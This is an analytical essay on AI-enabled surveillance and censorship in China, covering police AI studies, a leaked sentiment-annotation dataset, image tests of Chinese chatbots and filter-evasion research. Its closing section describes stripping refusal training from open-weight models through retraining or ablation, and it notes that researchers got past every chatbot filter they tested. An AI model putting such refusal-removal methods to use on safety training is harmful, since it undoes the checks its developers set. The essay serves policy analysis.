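Police AI weakened the effect of weather on unrest. With an average amount of police AI, a one-unit increase in unrest-prone weather raised unrest by about 0.92 units. Each additional standard deviation of AI reduced that effect by about 0.23, or a quarter. AI and cameras together reduced it by at least half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools also had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects better governance in prefectures with more police AI.

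The evidence is indirect. In two of the four versions of the calculation, the result for AI alone is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. According to MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, the economists acknowledge that they "cannot directly estimate the effect" of the technology on unrest. They also say their findings do not mean AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

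The study gives Xiao better evidence than he had in 2019 that AI strengthens control, but it does not show that officials can predict opposition. Face recognition may reduce unrest because the police arrest people they recognise from an earlier protest, or because potential protesters fear that cameras will identify them. In either case, the state could prevent further protests without having predicted the earlier one.

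The results also support his concern about exports. Companies that won police contracts after local unrest became about three times as likely to start selling abroad. Within two years they had produced about 49% more software, including products for commercial customers.

### Informers or machines

Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, agrees with Xiao that China tries to stop opposition early, but thinks it relies more on people than on technology. In an interview with Cheung, *Minxin Pei on China’s Surveillance State* (2024), he calls this approach "preventive repression" and traces it to the lessons the Party drew from Tiananmen, long before modern AI.

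Pei estimates that China has as many as 15 million informants. Only about 3% of the largest group's reports concern known enemies of the Party, such as dissidents. The rest describe what is going on in society, so that officials hear of trouble early. Local governments also divide neighbourhoods into "grids" of roughly 1,000 people, each with an attendant who reports problems through a phone app. Pei bases much of his research on local authorities' yearbooks, which list their achievements but reveal little about the secret work of police spies.

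He thinks observers overrate the technology. A mask or hat can confuse a camera, while nobody knows which colleague is an informer. The system watches just under 1% of the population, and he believes doubling that number could overwhelm it. In his view, its greatest weakness is that it watches known threats and cannot foresee unknown ones. He still considers it much more powerful than the Stasi, the East German secret police, because Chinese police can locate people as soon as they turn on their phones.

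Weber (2025), of the German Council on Foreign Relations, replies in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that AI is starting to fill the gaps. Weber accepts that intimidation works best when someone knocks on the door, and that most surveillance equipment only monitors people. But China now has about 700 million cameras, and two regional projects combine data on more than a fifth of the population. Leaders can see events without relying on local officials, who often hide bad news. If this works, it will remove one of the divisions between central and local government that helped netizens in 2011.

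Weber expects drones, self-driving cars and humanoid robots to take over more of the physical work. In March 2025 a police bureau in Hangzhou introduced a humanoid robot that is part of a network of patrolling machines. So far, Chinese police robots are allowed to identify suspicious behaviour but not to arrest anyone. Weber's most alarming examples, such as a car that locks its doors and drives a dissident to a police station, are hypothetical. Pei's account still describes the present better, even if Weber is right about where the system is going.

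They also differ on whether machines will save money. Weber says the Party wants a system that needs few people, and Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI. Pei replies that cameras need constant cleaning and upgrading, and that local governments, which pay 85% of the domestic security budget, are short of money. The Carnegie Endowment says it is unclear whether AI has significantly reduced the total cost.

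### Crowds that surveillance did not stop

In October 2022 a protester hung banners from a bridge in Beijing calling for elections, an end to COVID-19 lockdowns and the removal of Xi Jinping. The following month a fire killed ten people in a high-rise in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, and many people blamed the lockdown there. Thousands protested in several cities, holding up blank sheets of paper. The largest protests were in Shanghai, more than 3,000 kilometres from the fire. Weber says they were probably the biggest anti-government demonstrations since 1989.

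Pei told Cheung that the protests surprised Beijing partly because they began on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty. The authorities in Shanghai had to wait for instructions, a delay that more cameras would not have avoided. They lost the first 24 hours, when a crackdown is most likely to prevent imitation. Xiao had noted a similar delay among censors in 2011.

Two years later, tens of thousands of students in Henan province began cycling overnight from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, 65 kilometres away, to eat dumplings. Many carried the national flag. The authorities could watch the rides for weeks but did not foresee how popular they would become, and abruptly stopped them in November 2024 when the cyclists blocked the road. The case shows that officials with plenty of data can still misjudge a crowd, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can find dissidents, because the students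 were not opposing the government.

Weber thinks human mistakes and unpredictable behaviour will keep causing the Party trouble, however much surveillance it has. In his 2023 chapter, Xiao does not discuss the previous year's lockdown protests. He still writes that government agencies can "predict activity" and take pre-emptive action against perceived threats.

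## 2025 and 2026: generative AI as a tool of censorship and of resistance

Until 2023, Xiao had written about AI mainly as a surveillance tool. He returned to the subject of censorship because large language models, a kind of generative AI, could write text and also do reading that had once taken thousands of human censors.

### The leaked dataset

Marc Hofer, who runs the newsletter NetAskari, found about 300 gigabytes of data, containing 133,000 items, on an unsecured server linked to the search company Baidu. News of the find spread in March 2025. China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, examined a small part of the data and found that every article came with the same instruction to a language model. The model was to act as "a meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and put the article into one of 38 categories. The stated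 purpose was "public opinion monitoring".

Many of the categories were harmless, such as culture and sports. The three highest-priority categories were military affairs, social developments and current affairs. "Social developments" included emergencies and disputes over people's livelihoods, and one of the articles advised families of people the Shanghai police had detained without charge. Taiwan's political situation was the only specific example in the list.

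Public opinion monitoring is an industry that warns clients about online anger before it grows. According to China Media Project, it began with one of Xiao's cases, the Shanxi brick kilns of 2007, which showed officials how fast a scandal could spread. State media, technology companies and universities soon set up monitoring centres, and by 2013 local governments made up 57% of the clients. In the dataset, a machine was given monitoring work that people had been doing for years.

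Xiao examined the data for the technology news site TechCrunch. Parvez (2025) reports in *Leaked AI Dataset Reveals China's Censorship Ambitions* that Xiao called it clear evidence of an intention to use language models for repression. In a comment quoted by Global Voices (2025), Xiao said a model trained on such instructions would "significantly improve the efficiency and granularity of state-led ...".

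"Clear evidence" is too strong, because nobody has established who made the dataset. China Media Project could not confirm that it came from Baidu, or find out whether a regulator had chosen the categories. The instruction also tells the model only to sort articles, not to delete them. Still, a company with purely commercial aims would hardly rank military news first. A guide published by China's internet regulator, and translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is firmer evidence of what officials want. It encourages central, provincial and local government offices to use AI models for several purposes, including more effective surveillance.

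### How a language model reads a joke

*Advanced Chinese AI Censorship System Exposed by Dataset Leaked Online* (Apostol, 2025) reports that TechCrunch found the system looked for political satire as well as open criticism. Satire shows the difference between a language model and a keyword filter most clearly.

Netizens have long used Winnie-the-Pooh to mock Xi Jinping. If someone asks a chatbot to draw "a yellow bear in a red shirt", a keyword filter misses the reference because the request names neither Xi nor Pooh. Banning the word "bear" would also block harmless requests, such as those for children's stories. A language model has learned from a huge amount of text which ideas go together, so it can connect the description to Pooh and Pooh to Xi, and then label the request as political satire. It could do the same with a new description that no censor had put on a list.

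Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, ended the conversation immediately when it received this request, according to *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025). But Chinese engineers told the news outlet Initium Media that their work was like Whac-a-Mole, because human trainers constantly had to think of euphemisms that might get through. Ernie may therefore have ended the conversation only because a trainer had already thought of the bear.

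### "State control at machine speed"

Xiao made a broader argument at a China Salon, an event held by the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation that supports democracy groups abroad. He said the Party's ultimate goal was "state control at machine speed" and that it also wanted "semantic sovereignty", meaning control over what words mean as well as what information circulates.

He and the other speaker, the technology specialist David Lin, said that Chinese developers trained their models on "poisoned" data, which left out sensitive subjects and mixed in propaganda. A model trained this way can write the state's account, whereas older censors could only delete what other people had written. In 2017 Xiao had hoped that netizens would use the term "Zhao country" to separate the nation from the Party, but he now saw the Party using AI to shape political language in its favor.

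*Controlling information in the age of AI* includes an example from July 2025, when contaminated food gave hundreds of children lead poisoning. Researchers asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about the scandal, and it replied that the government was already investigating and that its priority was to protect people's lives and health. DeepSeek was equally vague when they asked who was responsible. Officials had to order news portals to take this line during the brick kiln scandal, but DeepSeek gave it directly to users who asked.

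Chinese rules also support the claim about training data. Ryan and colleagues explain that a national standard issued in 2025 requires developers to exclude any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal or undesirable". In testing, a model must refuse at least 95% of forbidden questions and fewer than 5% of permitted ones. A set of test questions published to accompany the standard lists "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values.

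### Testing the models with pictures

Ryan and colleagues tested how the models described images, because earlier research had focused on text. They collected 160 images on 12 sensitive subjects, including the Tiananmen massacre and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, and added control images on other subjects. They asked four Chinese and two American models to describe each image and explain its significance. They wrote the prompts in English, simplified Chinese (standard on the mainland) and traditional Chinese (standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong), and ran every test three times.

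They also ran two of the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu AI's GLM, through two providers, one based in Singapore and one in the United States. If a model refused to answer through the Singapore provider but answered through the American one, the censorship probably came from a filter that the Singapore provider had added.

| Model and provider | Share of sensitive images described |
|---|---|
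| Qwen, Singapore-based | Under 30% |
| Qwen, US-based, asked in English | 98% |
| Qwen, US-based, asked in simplified Chinese | 80% |
| Qwen, US-based, asked in traditional Chinese | 65% |
| GLM, US-based | Nearly all |

GLM described none of the images of Party leaders or Uyghur protests when accessed through its Singapore-based provider. Most of GLM's refusals therefore came from an outside filter, while Qwen's came from both a filter and its training.

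Semantic sovereignty is easier to see in the wording of the answers. When shown images related to Tiananmen, the Chinese models avoided words such as "crackdown" and "reform", and even "Beijing". Three of them tended to write about order and unity. The clearest example was Ernie's response to a photograph of a Falun Gong protest in London. When asked in English, it mentioned that the Chinese government persecuted the group, but when asked in simplified Chinese, it told the user to "consciously resist the infiltration of cults".

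That is close to what Xiao described, but the control was uneven. Ernie did not describe a picture of purged officials in English, but in traditional Chinese it added without being asked that one general had reportedly killed himself. Qwen, accessed through its Singapore-based provider, also failed to answer 15% of the prompts in a control group made up mostly of foreign protests, such as Black Lives Matter marches and a farmers' protest in India. A filter that blocks these is reacting to crowds with placards, which is much cruder control than deciding what words mean. ChatGPT was often cautious too, and Google's Gemini was the most open of the six.

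The speakers at the China Salon also warned that AI-generated Chinese propaganda was influencing models made elsewhere. There is evidence that ordinary state media has a similar effect. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* examined CulturaX, an open collection of training text. About 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, closely matched state-coordinated media, roughly 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain Party meetings, the share reached 24%. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) call the effect of training a model on what remains after censorship "censorship bias". But Fortune (2026) points out that the evidence does not show Beijing deliberately manipulating American models.

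### Old filters around new models

Xiao also helped test Chinese chatbots for *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote with three others. In March 2025 the team asked five chatbots 80 sensitive questions, in three written forms and five times each. They recorded the data passing between each service and the user's browser, so they could see text that the chatbots never displayed.

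All five services had put separate filters around their models, one to check the user's question and another to check the answer as the model wrote it. Training evidently did not control the models' answers well enough for the companies to rely on it alone. Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of the 240 versions of the questions at least once, while ByteDance's Doubao blocked only 14.

The filters on questions were very consistent, but those on answers were not. In 349 cases, a service blocked its own answer to a question at least once, but it did so all five times in only 29 of them. When the team asked Qwen who led China, it wrote a reply naming Xi Jinping, which the service then replaced with an error message. Services often sent most of an answer to the user's computer before hiding it. Some of the chatbots' web searches also returned links to sites that the Great Firewall blocks, including CDT.

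The lists still included old jokes. Four of the chatbots refused to explain "May 35th", a way of writing 4 June, the date of the Tiananmen massacre. DeepSeek's filter reacted to a song about the grass-mud horse, 16 years after the meme first appeared. The team got past every filter it tested. These results make "machine speed" sound less impressive, because the most dependable part of the system was also the most old-fashioned.

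These tests cover services as they were in early 2025, and companies have since changed the services. At the start of that year, DeepSeek's R1 model listed China's territorial disputes in the South China Sea in detail. Global Voices reports that four months later, an updated version gave less information and defended the official position more firmly.

### Why censors still need people

In September 2025, a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. Someone in China sent a colleague a WeChat message joking about Xi and immortality. The message stayed on the sender's computer but disappeared from his phone and never reached the colleague. Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, tells this story in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) to show how far automated censorship reaches into private conversation.

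Law argues that such systems have a built-in weakness, which scholars call the "authoritarian data problem". People who fear punishment keep quiet or write in code, so a repressive state collects fewer examples of the speech it wants its software to recognise. Posts from foreign platforms help only a little, because people there discuss Chinese politics in a different style. AI therefore does the first scan, and human censors decide the ambiguous cases. Ryan and colleagues found the same division of labour in more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers, although they expect the need for human reviewers to shrink.

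Automated systems also make embarrassing mistakes. Human Rights in China (2026), which Xiao once ran, reported in July that a Tencent platform had apparently blocked an official video of the Party's 105th anniversary celebrations for suspected violations of national policy.

A language model can often work out the meaning of a phrase it has never seen, so it catches indirect references such as "the bear in the red shirt" better than a keyword filter does. Law therefore goes too far when he writes that AI "cannot censor ideas it has never read". His argument is stronger for a crisis, when many people start saying new things at once and censors have little time to correct the model. In November 2022, for example, protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave software no words to classify.

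### Two researchers who do not see a winner

Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, two of the three researchers behind the 2013 study of which posts censors deleted, discussed the longer term with the political scientist Rory Truex in his interview *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* Neither thinks AI naturally favours governments or citizens. Pan recalled that people once called social media "liberation technology", the heading under which the *Journal of Democracy* printed Xiao's 2011 article. Social media made publishing far cheaper and helped people coordinate, but it did not bring democracy.

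Roberts made the point that best supports Xiao's current view when she compared chatbots to television when it had only a few channels. A small number of companies now answer a large share of people's questions, and China can block ChatGPT and regulate the companies at home. In 2011 Xiao argued that pressure on a single website no longer worked because a post could spread by many routes. Pressure on a single company may work again if people ask a chatbot instead of each other.

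Pan is less worried about persuasion. She doubts that the large effects researchers find in experiments will carry over into daily life, because people have limited attention, many sources and a habit of discounting what they read. This is a serious objection to semantic sovereignty, because a model can produce the official account every time without convincing anyone. Censorship can also annoy people who have no interest in politics. Pan once asked DeepSeek about visiting a section of the Great Wall, and it deleted the whole conversation, including the ticket information, when Mao Zedong came up.

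Pan said Chinese officials accept many false alarms in surveillance to avoid missing one real threat, and Truex added that wrongly accused people become angry. Roberts thought a more accurate surveillance system might cause less of this backlash and so be stronger. But she also suggested that citizens could use AI to search millions of government documents for evidence of corruption. The Party has crushed most of the organisations that used to do this work, and software could do some of it without anyone having to meet.

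### "AI jiu-jitsu"

In an interview that Radio Free Asia published in July 2026, *萧强：民主与专制新冷战开打 “AI柔术”思维对抗庞大国家机器*, Xiao said that ChatGPT had made him optimistic in 2023, much as the early internet and Google once had. He thought the free world's advanced models would put pressure on the Great Firewall. In less than two years, he decided that history was repeating itself. The government quickly issued rules for generative AI, and Chinese companies combined American open-source methods with 20 years of censorship experience. He compared the result to Baidu, which had served both economic growth and political control.

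Xiao thought the controlled internet was now better placed to compete abroad with the free one than it had been before, because Chinese AI models were among the best in the world and people who did not want to pay for American ones would use them. He also cited a 2025 leak of more than 100,000 internal documents from Geedge, a company founded by the man known as the father of the Great Firewall. Human Rights in China's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System* lists Myanmar, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia among the countries whose internet providers received Geedge's systems. Xiao added that Chinese experts had helped Myanmar's government monitor dissidents.

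He returned to the harsher language he had mostly avoided since 2019. He said China had been a case of "digital authoritarianism" and was now moving rapidly towards "digital totalitarianism". He worried that propaganda would become harder to notice once it was part of the AI answers people relied on all day. In 2017 he had argued that people lose trust in the government when they discover a deleted post, but they can't see what has been left out of a smoothly written answer.

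Xiao responded that civil society should behave "like water", finding the cracks in the state's machinery and being everywhere but hard to catch. He called one way of doing this "AI jiu-jitsu", after the martial art that turns an opponent's strength against him. Researchers would use simple tools to remove the ideological training from Chinese models and recover their underlying abilities. According to Radio Free Asia's summary, he hoped the worldwide market for Chinese AI might then become a market for free AI.

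The proposal is technically plausible because many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Developers first train a model on large amounts of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, and later train it to refuse certain questions or answer them in an approved way. Anyone with a copy of the weights can train the model again on uncensored answers. They can also look for the internal activity that produces refusals and disable it, a method called ablation. Pan mentioned both techniques to Truex as ways to offset political limits. The image tests suggest that some models need less work, since GLM described nearly everything when run on an American service.

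But retraining a model to speak freely does not teach it facts it never learned. Xiao says removing the ideology restores a model's own abilities, yet he and Lin also said that its training data were poisoned. If so, a model freed from its restrictions will discuss Tiananmen but repeat what it learned from state media. Ernie's English answer about Falun Gong suggests that at least some Chinese models have learned much that their makers don't want them to say. That is encouraging for AI jiu-jitsu, but it also means that "poisoned" overstates the problem.

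Getting such models to people in China would be harder. Most people use a company's own app, and Chinese services commonly require a phone number tied to the user's identity card. In July 2023 the authorities reportedly ordered two AI services to close for not meeting legal requirements. Demand may also be weak, as it was among the Beijing students who did not use a free circumvention tool. But a chatbot that people already wanted for schoolwork or coding would at least give them a reason to install it.

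Ryan and colleagues note that open weights also make it cheaper for Chinese companies to build censorship and surveillance tools. Companies could also stop publishing their best models, and then, as Pan said, it would be hard to imagine people using them independently. Foreign governments that buy Chinese systems to control their citizens will not want a version without the controls.

Like his 2011 argument, Xiao's proposal looks for gaps in the state's control. In 2011 the gaps were at the borders between provinces, and thousands of netizens inside China exploited them by copying posts and making jokes. Now they are between a model and the restrictions its makers have added, and the people best placed to exploit them are programmers, many of them abroad. In his 2011 article Xiao could cite a factory that had moved and a public joke that censors had failed to stop, but for AI jiu-jitsu he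 could cite only research and tools still in development. He called it a "necessary" way of thinking for civil society, but did not predict that it would weaken the Party's control.
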